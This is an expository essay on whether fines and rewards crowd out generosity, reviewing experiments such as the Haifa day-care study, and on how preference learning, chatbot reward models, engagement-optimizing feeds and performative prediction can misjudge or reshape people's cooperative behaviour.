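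For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had waited. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

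| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals climbed for several weeks after the fine began, settled at about twice their old level and stayed there after the fine ended. Judging by the change at the other four centres, the fine added about nine late arrivals a week. Ten centres is a small sample, but each of the six with the fine had a larger increase than any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of randomly picking the six centres with the largest increases would have been 1 in 210.

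Most parents arrived on time throughout. A typical centre had about 34 children, and so roughly 170 pick-ups a week. About 5 percent of these were late before the fine and 11 percent after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience. The fine turned her waiting into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. In the second, parents had been punctual because they didn't know what the owner might do about lateness, which might have included expelling the child. When she responded with a small fine, they concluded that she was mild and would do nothing worse.

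If the first explanation is right, the fine weakened the parents' consideration for the teacher. If the second is right, the parents may have been selfish all along and learned only that lateness was less risky than they had feared. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that their data can't refute either explanation.

Parents kept coming late after the fine ended. The second explanation accounts for this more easily, because parents who have learned that an owner is mild don't forget it. On the first explanation, they should have gone back to treating the teacher's time as a favour once it was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why they didn't. So the best-known example of crowding out may not be a case of it.

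Gneezy and Rustichini support the first explanation with another of their experiments, in which they paid students 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students offered an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than students who had heard nothing about extra payment. The offer couldn't have taught students that a daycare owner was lenient, so the tiny payment itself seems to have changed how they saw the task. But students answering an IQ test aren't doing a teacher a favour, as parents who arrive on time are, and they may have found the offer insulting.

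### Testing whether a fine is a price

Later researchers turned the day-care study into an online survey. They asked people how they would behave as parents at a day-care centre, and randomly assigned them to one of two fines or to an appeal to social norms. With a fine, respondents said they would be late less often, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine ended. A similar survey about reporting income for tax gave the same result. Neither survey showed much sign of crowding out, although the social appeals influenced people's answers.

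The surveys are weak evidence about what parents do, because people may not know how a fine would affect them. The respondents also expected other people to react to the fine as they would themselves, and like Miller and Ratner's students, they may have overestimated how much money influences people. Still, the surveys make it harder to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) ran a stronger test. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no penalty for this, one had to pay the partner a small fine, and one had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. On average, the three groups kept the agreement equally often.

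Kornhauser and colleagues had measured how much each participant cared about other people's payoffs. When there was a fine, the prosocial participants kept the agreement less often and the selfish ones kept it more often, so the two changes cancelled out in that average. This is what we would expect from the example of the woman in the park and her selfish neighbour.

In a fourth version, participants paid the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner. A payment to the partner can seem like compensation, but a payment to a third party looks more like a punishment. This fine made prosocial participants more likely to keep the agreement, which is good evidence that a fine can crowd out social preferences when people see it as a price. It also makes the first explanation of the Haifa result more plausible than the original data suggest, because parents paid that fine to the owner as part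 of their childcare bill.

Larger and more familiar fines usually deter people. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. Every driver already knew that running a red light carried a penalty, so a higher fine was unlikely to change how they saw the offence. The red-light fine was also a hundred times what a late parent paid. It was 1,000 shekels in Israel at the time of the day-care study.

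### How common crowding out is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes don't claim that the fifty experiments they surveyed show how often incentives crowd out social preferences in everyday life. Researchers chose games in which people had such preferences to begin with. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that these games reveal little about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals, on outcomes from school grades to blood donation. They corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results. Small, noisy studies have to find large effects to look striking, so if they report larger effects than precise studies do, some of their weaker results have probably gone unpublished. After the correction, financial incentives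 had almost no average effect on performance in field experiments. In laboratory experiments the partial correlation was 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), which means that incentives explained about half a percent of the variation in performance that other factors had left unexplained.

Crowding out could produce an average near zero, as in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment, where opposite reactions cancelled out. Most incentives could also have been too small or too badly designed to have any effect. If crowding out were the whole explanation, incentives should have worked well on dull tasks that nobody would do for pleasure, but Cala and colleagues found negligible effects across almost every kind of task and motivation. Their results are evidence against the view that people respond to money and little else. They are weaker evidence on whether incentives change motives,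 because they measure only performance.

The evidence is more reassuring for conservation. Governments and charities sometimes pay farmers and other land users to protect forests or water, and critics worry that people will stop caring for the land when the payments end. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 users of such resources made 44,540 decisions. The payments increased conservation and, on average, did not crowd it out after they ended. Vorlaufer and colleagues have doubts about the design of the experiments and how well they represent real programmes. We may learn little about the effects of ten years of payments from a game with a few paid rounds.

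The average may also hide crowding out among the most generous people. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to detect this. In rural Senegal, 2,058 people played two donation games with real money, in random order. In one game, they received a private reward that grew with their donation up to a threshold. People who would have given more than the threshold without a reward gained nothing extra from the part of their donation above it, so under separability the reward should not have affected that part. But these donors gave 13 percent less when there was a reward.

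The drop was large when the game with the reward came second and small when it came first. Lancker and colleagues conclude that the effect mostly disappears once the reward is gone, and that donors had not simply taken the threshold as a hint about how much to give. Neither conclusion seems reliable to me.

People who had seen the threshold in the first game could remember it in the second, and people who gave less because of the reward could go on giving less without it. Either effect would make the results of the two games similar when the reward came first.

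Small rewards for donors have had mixed results. In a field experiment with a public radio station, Chao (2015) found that economic incentives in a fundraising campaign can reduce the share of people who donate, because they draw attention away from the reasons for giving. In 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues replicated a result from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017). This supports the idea that rewards can put donors off, but their project covered online experiments and did not repeat a real fundraising campaign.

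The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports research that found the opposite among people with weak ties to a cause, who were more likely to donate if they would get a gift worth less than $3. The two results are compatible if rewards mainly discourage people who already want to give.

Crowding out also seems to depend on whether a good deed shows that someone is good. Mellström and Johannesson (2008) invited 262 Swedish students to take the health exam required to become blood donors. Offering payment cut the share of women who agreed from 52 to 30 percent but had no effect on men. The drop disappeared when students could give the payment to charity. A woman who is paid to give blood may look as if she did it for the money, and giving the payment away removes that suspicion.

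Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) extend this idea to vaccination in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*. People get vaccinated partly to protect themselves, so getting vaccinated was never proof of generosity that a payment could spoil. They predicted that paying people for such acts would not crowd out prosocial motivation, and their experiment supported the prediction. Self-interest plays some part in most of what people do at work and in shops, so this kind of crowding out may be limited to a fairly small set of purely generous acts.

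### Whether motives change for good

When an incentive's effects outlast it, the people who changed may not be the ones who faced it. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments in which an employer offered a wage and an employee chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first cost the employee 7. In some versions the employer could add a bonus or a fine of up to 80 points. That could make a selfish employee choose an effort of 12, which cost 77 points, but not 13, which cost 84. At 12, the two players gained 343 points between them. At 20 they would have gained 567, but the employer could get the last 8 units only through the employee's goodwill.

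When a bonus or fine was large enough to motivate a selfish employee, employees did no more than it rewarded. After the incentives ended, people who had experienced them cooperated less than people who had not, mostly because employers offered lower wages and employees gave less in return. Employees responded to any given wage much as before, so little of the difference seems to reflect a lasting change in their motives. The employers may have learned to rely on incentives, or to expect less from trust.

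Evidence from real jobs is harder to interpret. Burks and colleagues (2009) had bicycle messengers in Switzerland and the United States play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Messengers whose employers paid by performance were 12 to 15 percent more likely to defect on a partner who had cooperated. Burks and colleagues compared only messengers who were unlikely to have chosen their firm for its pay scheme, but this guards against a selection effect less well than random assignment would.

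A study of Chilean schools did use random assignment, and followed people for much longer. Fabian Kosse, Ranjita Rajan and Michela Tincani carried out the research, which Emmerich (2025) describes in *Competition in the Classroom*. A government programme guaranteed university places to the top 15 percent of pupils in each participating school, based on their results over two years. The researchers compared 64 schools in the programme with 64 others, covering more than 5,000 pupils. Competition for these places made pupils less helpful and less trusting, and the difference was still there four years after the competition ended.

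While the competition lasted, pupils had a practical reason not to help, because a classmate who did better could take their place in the top 15 percent. That reason was gone four years later, so the result is the strongest evidence here that an incentive can change people lastingly. But the study measured helpfulness by asking questions such as how willing pupils were to help without expecting anything in return, not by observing their behaviour. The programme also affected who went to university, and a pupil who narrowly missed a place might have become less trusting out of disappointment. Besides rewarding effort, the programme made classmates into rivals, which most bonuses and fines do not do.

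Henrich and colleagues (2005) had 1,128 people in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers and herders, play the ultimatum game. Average offers were higher in societies where people took a larger part in markets, so self-interested dealings do not seem to always erode social preferences. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that people who trade with strangers to mutual benefit may come to treat strangers fairly, much as Montesquieu thought.

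This finding is a correlation across societies, so it may arise because fair-minded people find it easier to trade. High offers may also be prudent rather than kind, since a selfish proposer will offer more if he expects low offers to be rejected. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention unpublished results in which people in the more market-based societies were more likely to reject low offers. Still, the finding counts against the idea that living with markets makes people stingy.

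The Chilean and cross-cultural findings may both be right, because both sides gain from a trade, while a pupil in the programme could gain a place only if someone else lost it. Kosse and colleagues suggest ranking disadvantaged pupils across a whole region, so that helping a classmate would hurt a pupil's own chances much less. If schools tried this, researchers could test whether the harm comes from competition in general or from pupils competing with people they see every day.

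## What AI systems that learn from choices assume about people

Preference learning trains an AI system to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. A recommendation system, for example, usually has a record of what people did but not why they did it, so designers who want it to serve people must work out their preferences from that record. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. Either method can make unselfish people look selfish, even though neither has to assume that people are selfish.

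### Three ways to turn behaviour into a score

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function, which gives each option a number for how much she wants it. People don't always pick the option they like best, so designers commonly assume that the chance of choosing an option a is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

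The sum covers every available option b, and β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher rewards. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the highest reward.

Suppose a woman often has $20 that she can keep or split evenly with a stranger, and she splits it three times out of four. Splitting is then three times as likely as keeping. The formula sets this ratio equal to exp(β × the difference in reward), so if β is 1, the reward for splitting is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The system has correctly learned that she prefers to share.

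Now suppose the designers let reward depend only on her own money, and assume that she wants more of it. Splitting gives her $10 and keeping gives her $20, so no positive β can make splitting more likely than keeping. The best fit is a β of zero, which means she chooses at random. The data are the same as before, but the system now treats her generosity as error. The formula is also the same, so the assumption of self-interest comes from the designers' choice of what reward can depend on.

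Developers of chatbots use a close relative of this method. Raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, to make the raters' picks as likely as possible under a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the choice formula with two options and β set to 1. If 73 percent of raters prefer reply A, its score should be 1 point higher than B's. Only the difference matters, since adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The ratings therefore show which reply people preferred, but not whether either reply did anyone any good. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to write replies that get high scores.

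Recommenders can skip the question of what people want. A feed may simply predict how likely a user is to click on each post or reply to it, and rank the posts by a weighted sum:

score = w₁·P(click) + w₂·P(reply)

Engagement optimization means choosing what to show people so as to maximize clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. Suppose a click counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A neighbour's request for help with moving house has a 10 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2. An insult aimed at the user's football club has a 20 percent chance of a click and a 5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.7 and is shown first. Designers can build such a system without a theory of people's motives, and need one only to argue that the system is good for users.

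### Generous people can be consistent

Revealed preference requires choices to be consistent. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether generous people meet that standard. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. Each student made eight or eleven decisions, in which the number of tokens and their value to each person varied. In one decision, a student had 75 tokens, each worth 2 points if she kept it and 1 point if she passed it on, with each point worth ten cents. In another, the values were reversed.

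Someone who chooses division A when she could have had B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. A chain of such choices can reveal the same thing indirectly. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that she must then never choose B when A would have cost fewer tokens than she had.

A student could be generous and still break this rule. Suppose she passes on 60 of the 75 tokens when each is worth two points to her and one to her partner, which leaves her with 30 points and her partner with 60. When the values are reversed, she passes on only 15, so she gets 60 points and her partner gets 30. Each time, she could have produced the other division and had 15 tokens left over. No stable preference, selfish or generous, explains both choices.

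Only eighteen students broke one of the consistency axioms, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 percent of simulated students making eight random decisions failed it. Yet only 22.7 percent of the real students were perfectly selfish. Another 14.2 percent always equalized the payoffs, and 6.2 percent gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them. The rest fell somewhere in between.

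The mathematics of preference learning can therefore describe generous people as easily as selfish ones. The experiment provides less evidence about whether a person is equally generous in different settings, because each student made all the decisions in one session under the same anonymity. Andreoni and Miller expected preferences to shift with the rules of a game and its social setting. Such shifts would be a problem for a system that learns people's preferences in one setting and applies them in another.

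### What designers leave out

Designers decide what people can choose between and what to record. A feed may offer a user ten videos but no way to ask for fewer tomorrow. If a post prompts someone to visit a sick friend, the feed loses an hour of viewing time and does not record the visit.

Most systems also account for only one user at a time. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help getting out of a promise to help a friend move house. One reply gives a convincing excuse, and the other suggests offering the friend an hour of help. If 70 percent of raters prefer the excuse, it scores about 0.85 points higher. The raters may well have thought about the friend, but the friend didn't get to rate the replies.

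The last step is to treat a choice as evidence that the person who made it is better off. The economist Amartya Sen criticized this step in *Rational Fools* (1977), long before recommender systems existed. He pointed out that if economists define preferences by choices, and utility by preferences, then anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximize their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist." The definition is harmless until someone treats the utility number as a measure of the person's welfare. Sen complained that economists expected a single ranking of options to describe a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices.

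Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy when other people's welfare affects your own, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. You act from commitment when you do something because you think you should, whether or not you expect to feel better for it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare the person expects to gain.

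Suppose two women read about a famine and each gives $50, one because the news upsets her and the other because she thinks it is her duty. Their recorded choices are identical. If a feed stops showing them news of famines, the first woman is spared some distress and may well be happier. The second gains nothing and loses the chance to do what she considers her duty. Even the first might object, because, as Peacock notes, people who act from sympathy aren't necessarily trying to feel better. A feed that treats choices as a measure of welfare can't detect either woman's objection.

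### Two players who both defect

A designer who lets reward depend on other people's payoffs may still be unable to tell who is selfish. Suppose the conditional cooperator from the earlier prisoner's dilemma believes her partner will cooperate with probability p = 0.6. She defects, because defecting is worth 0.8 points more to her than cooperating. A selfish player with the same expectation also defects, but he gains more by it, since cooperating is worth 6 points to him and defecting is worth 20 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 14.

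However many games the system records at p = 0.6, it cannot use how often a player defects to distinguish a selfish player from a conditional cooperator. The selfish player gains 8 points by defecting and the conditional cooperator only 0.8, but the choice formula multiplies this gain by β, which the designer doesn't know either. The selfish player would defect more reliably if both had the same β. But a careful conditional cooperator with a β of 5 and an erratic selfish player with a β of 0.5 both have a product of 4, so the formula predicts that they defect equally often.

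| Chance of defecting | Expects 60% to cooperate | Expects 80% to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, β = 5 | 98% | 5% |
| Selfish player, β = 0.5 | 98% | 99% |

At p = 0.8, one or two games are enough. But people in a distrustful setting rarely have such high expectations, so most of the extra data a designer collects there is uninformative.

Mistakes about beliefs make this worse. Suppose the system starts by treating the two players in the table as equally likely and wrongly assumes that everyone expects 80 percent cooperation. After a single defection at p = 0.6, it would put the chance that the player is selfish at about 95 percent, whereas a correct assumption would have left it at 50 percent. The system might then advise her to defect on a partner she trusts, when she would rather cooperate.

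Knowing her belief on one occasion therefore keeps the system from drawing a false conclusion, but doesn't show whether she is a conditional cooperator or a free rider. If her expectations vary, the designer can use a record of them to check whether she cooperates when she expects others to. The Zurich experimenters could separate the two types without waiting for expectations to change, because their questions covered both cases where others cooperate and cases where they don't.

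### Potato chips, salad and session length

A user's choices may also conflict with what she wants on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach.

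Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and would like to leave once it has had enough. The researchers treat the deliberate self's wishes as what the user really wants.

Let v be the average value of an item to the deliberate self, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, q is the chance that the deliberate self wants more, and m is the chance that the item hooks the impulsive self. (Kleinberg and colleagues call m "moreishness" and write it as p.) If the user opens the app, then on average

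items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·m/(1 − m)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted. The second covers those she viewed after she had had enough, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | q | m | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
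| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will stand | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both keep her for 20 items, but one is worth nothing to her and the other is worth 20, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If m rises any further, she stops opening the app and viewing falls from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the feed that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero benefit.

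The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading them. Making the feed more moreish can still leave users better off, up to a point, if moreish items are also more valuable.

The model assumes that users can predict fairly well how a visit will turn out. Someone who keeps underestimating how long she will stay could keep opening the app even though the visits leave her worse off. The model also describes a conflict between impulse and deliberation, which differs from one between selfishness and generosity. On reflection, a user may want to close the app for a self-interested reason, such as studying for her own exam. Engagement optimization makes people look more selfish than they are only if their considered wishes are more generous than their impulses, which Kleinberg and colleagues do not claim.

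### What students would pay for everyone to quit

In that model, users open the app deliberately, so whether they come back should reveal more about their welfare than how long they stay. But people may deliberately use something they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found this among American college students in 2023.

The researchers first asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question, but told students to assume that all participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. The answers could have consequences, because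 the researchers said they would carry out a mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to quit if the others had the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

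If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses the app and would be at −$79 if she alone quit. Using it is $55 better for her than quitting alone, so she opens the app. A recommender that infers she prefers using TikTok to not using it is right as long as everyone else uses it too, but the app never offers her the option she likes best, a campus without TikTok.

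Bursztyn and colleagues compare the trap to a prisoner's dilemma, and the middle row of the table suggests that it is hard to escape. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to quit when most others were likely to, whereas the conditional cooperator would have been happy to quit at that point. Some of that may be because friends at other universities would have stayed on the app. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that students most often mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they used a platform they would rather do without. Students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone too, and including them raised the average amount students would pay for a mass deactivation from $24 to $43.

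These averages may not hold for students in general. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The Instagram average of $6 is also small. But students wanted a substantial payment before they would let everyone lose navigation apps, so the method doesn't make every product look like a trap.

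Students could fall into the trap however selfish or generous they are. It shows that users can harm one another in ways a system can't detect by studying each of them separately. Consideration for others can disappear from the data in the same way. If a student stays off TikTok so that her friends feel less pressure to join, the platform has no reason to treat her differently from a student who isn't interested.

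### Habits and stated wishes

Lehman (2023) argues in *Machine Love* that systems built on revealed preference reinforce people's existing habits. A system that assumes people's choices are optimal will offer them more of what they already choose, whether or not they later approve of it. Engagement optimization also favours activities people can keep doing for a long time, which tend to be familiar, comfortable or addictive. It disfavours personal growth because growth is often uncomfortable.

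Lehman illustrates this with a simulated agent that moves around a grid to meet a series of needs, from shelter up to belonging and self-actualization. In a supportive version, the squares that attract the agent most also meet its needs fastest. In an adversarial version, Lehman adds very attractive squares that satisfy the need for belonging only slowly, much as scrolling through a feed may soothe loneliness without curing it. The agent can then spend its time on these squares and neglect its other needs. Lehman programmed the agent to prefer attractive squares, so the simulation makes the argument clearer but is not evidence about people.

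A system that reinforces whatever people do will encourage good habits, such as donating every month, as readily as bad ones, such as quarrelling every night. It favours selfishness only if the recorded behaviour is more selfish than people would like it to be, as when a conditional cooperator defects because she expects others to defect. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that choices are weaker evidence of welfare when an AI system has helped create the wants it satisfies.

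Asking people what they want is an obvious but imperfect remedy. Sen thought it was a mistake to rely on choices alone when other information is available, but stated preferences are also biased, and people often overstate their own generosity. The Polish students, for instance, thought they were more likely to return a lost wallet than people in Poland turned out to be. A system trained on such answers could make the opposite mistake and assume people are more generous than their behavior shows. Ratings of chatbot replies may have the same weakness, because a rater can pick the high-minded reply without giving anything up.

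Andreoni and Miller avoided both problems by offering people real-money choices that are rare in everyday life, such as how much to give at several different prices. Bursztyn and colleagues came close to this when they offered to close TikTok for a whole campus. Platforms could do something similar on a small scale. A user who says she wants fewer arguments in her feed but keeps clicking on them may be giving in to impulse, or may have said it to sound sensible. The platform could let her set a limit each morning on how many arguments it shows her that evening. If she keeps choosing a low limit after several duller evenings, she probably meant what she said. The platform could also find wishes that depend on other people by letting a group of friends set a limit that applies only if they all agree.

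## When predictions about people feed back into their behaviour

A system that makes wrong predictions about people can also change their behaviour, and then learn from the changed behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant will probably default. The bank charges her a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she does, the bank's next model learns from her default as though the prediction had not contributed to it. The borrower doesn't have to know about the prediction for this to happen, whereas Merton's bank run needed depositors who believed a rumour.

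Performative prediction is the mathematical study of how predictions change the behaviour they predict, and it makes no assumption about whether people are selfish. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the field covers the effects of a model's individual predictions, whereas MacKenzie studied what happens when people put an economic theory into practice. The field's results are still relevant to selfishness, because perfectly accurate predictions can keep a mostly cooperative population defecting.

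### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once a company puts that model to use. Let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. A model can then be good in two ways:

- A stable model θ* has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ*)). No other model would fit the data it brings about any better.
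- An optimal model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Every rival has to face the data that it would itself bring about.

Whenever companies retrain, they look for a stable model, which is one that further retraining would not change. They collect data under the current model, fit a new one, put it to use and repeat. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a company with a stable model finds no reason in its data to doubt it, even if a different model would have led to smaller errors.

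Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how much a change in the data can shift the slope of that curve. Roughly, people's reaction to the model must be weak relative to how clearly the data identify the best one.

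The condition is simpler if the model is a single forecast of the percentage of people who will cooperate and the company uses squared error. Then γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, which means that raising the forecast by one percentage point must change actual cooperation by less than one percentage point.

Suppose the share of people who cooperate is always 30 percent plus half the forecast, and a company uses each result as its next forecast. If it first forecasts 90 percent, 75 percent cooperate, then 67.5, and the share keeps falling towards 60. Starting with a forecast of 10 percent gives 35, then 47.5, and also approaches 60. The distance from 60 halves every time, so a low first forecast does no lasting harm. This convergence follows from a theorem, but only experiments can show whether people react so mildly to real forecasts.

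### Two forecasts that both come true

The conditional cooperator from the earlier prisoner's dilemma switches from defecting to cooperating only when she puts the chance that her partner will cooperate above 5/7. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who play in random pairs, ten always cooperate, ten always defect, and the other 80 are like her and believe whatever forecast a platform publishes.

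If the platform forecasts 10 percent cooperation, the 80 defect and exactly 10 people cooperate. If it forecasts 90 percent, the 80 cooperate, bringing the total to exactly 90. When a share c of the players cooperate, the average payoff is 10c² + 20c(1 − c) + 5(1 − c)².

| Published forecast | People who cooperate | Average payoff | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.95 | 0.09 |
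| 90% | 90 | 9.95 | 0.09 |

The last column compares the forecast with each person's choice, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. With the lower forecast, the platform is off by 0.9 for the ten people who cooperate and by 0.1 for the 90 who defect. With the higher forecast, 90 people cooperate and ten defect, so the platform is again off by 0.1 for 90 people and by 0.9 for ten. Both forecasts are stable and optimal, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, although the average player scores 4 points less per game with the lower one.

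The convergence condition fails here because of the jump at 5/7. A forecast of 71 percent leads 10 people to cooperate and a forecast of 72 percent leads 90 to, so a one-point change in the forecast changes cooperation by 80 points. Closer to 5/7 the ratio grows without limit, so no value of ε is large enough to bound it. Retraining still settles after one round, but the result depends on the first forecast. A platform that starts from a distrustful period and forecasts 60 percent will see 10 percent cooperate, and will forecast 10 percent from then on. If its first forecast were 75 percent, cooperation among the same people would settle at 90 percent.

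Retraining can also fail to settle when the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so a company that keeps retraining will switch its forecast between 1 and 0 for ever. Drivers can behave a little like this when they crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be quiet.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast always makes it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by proving that at least one published forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The theorem does not show whether there are several such forecasts, or whether people would be better off with one than with another.

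Real people are less gullible than the 80 in this example, but a few games under the 10 percent forecast would convince them too.

### An accurate forecast that nobody will cooperate

Those 80 people cooperate when they expect others to. In other situations people cooperate only when they are needed, so an optimistic forecast can make them cooperate less. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models a group that can avert a shared danger, such as an epidemic, if enough of its members contribute.

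Suppose ten people have 10 points each and care only about their own payoffs. Each can give up 2 points to cooperate. If fewer than five cooperate, everyone faces a 40 percent chance of losing the 10 points. Each person cooperates only if she expects exactly four others to, because cooperating then leaves her with 8 points, while not cooperating leaves her with an expected 6. A platform publishes a forecast of who will cooperate, and everyone believes it.

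- If the platform names five people, each of them sees four other names and cooperates. The remaining five see that the group has enough cooperators and keep their money. The forecast comes true and the average payoff is 9.
- If it names seven, everyone thinks that enough others will cooperate, so nobody does. The platform retrains and forecasts that nobody will cooperate. Now no single person could make a difference, so the forecast comes true and the average expected payoff is 6.
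- If it names four, each of the other six thinks she is the missing fifth, and all six cooperate. The platform then names those six, and nobody cooperates after that.

Only a first forecast of exactly five cooperators leads to lasting success. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number from zero to ten, the chance of that is 1 in 11. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, it is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove a general version for groups in which everyone interacts with everyone else and trusts the forecasts completely. In these groups, retraining for accuracy settles within two rounds, and the probability that it ends with no cooperation approaches 1 as the group grows.

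In simulations with 20 players in a network, players trusted the forecasts less after inaccurate ones. A forecaster trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was very low. One trained for the players' welfare did better, but its forecasts were less accurate, and it had to limit its errors so that players would keep trusting it.

Sometimes no accurate forecast can help. Suppose three people stand in a row, and each needs at least two-thirds of a group made up of herself and her immediate neighbours to cooperate. Each person at the end needs the middle person to cooperate. But if both ends cooperate, the middle person's group succeeds without her, so she would rather keep her money. The people at the ends then have no reason to cooperate either, so the only accurate forecast is that all three defect.

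The results show that a forecaster can make people cooperate less even when it aims only at accuracy. They don't show that forecasts make people selfish, because these players are selfish from the start. The better results from the forecaster trained for welfare would be harder to reproduce, because it knew exactly how the players made their decisions, which no real platform does.

### Making people easier to predict

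A company can reduce its prediction errors by fitting its model to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. If it understands its own influence, it can also reduce them by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

A small change to the earlier population gives the platform a reason to steer people's behaviour. If five of the ten unconditional cooperators become conditional cooperators, the two forecasts that come true are 5 and 90 percent, with average squared errors of 0.0475 and 0.09. A platform that knows this and cares only about accuracy will publish the lower forecast, and the average payoff will be about 5.5. If five of the unconditional defectors became conditional cooperators instead, the forecasts would be 10 and 95 percent, and the same platform would publish the higher one, because its errors are smaller when behaviour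 is more uniform, whether selfish or cooperative.

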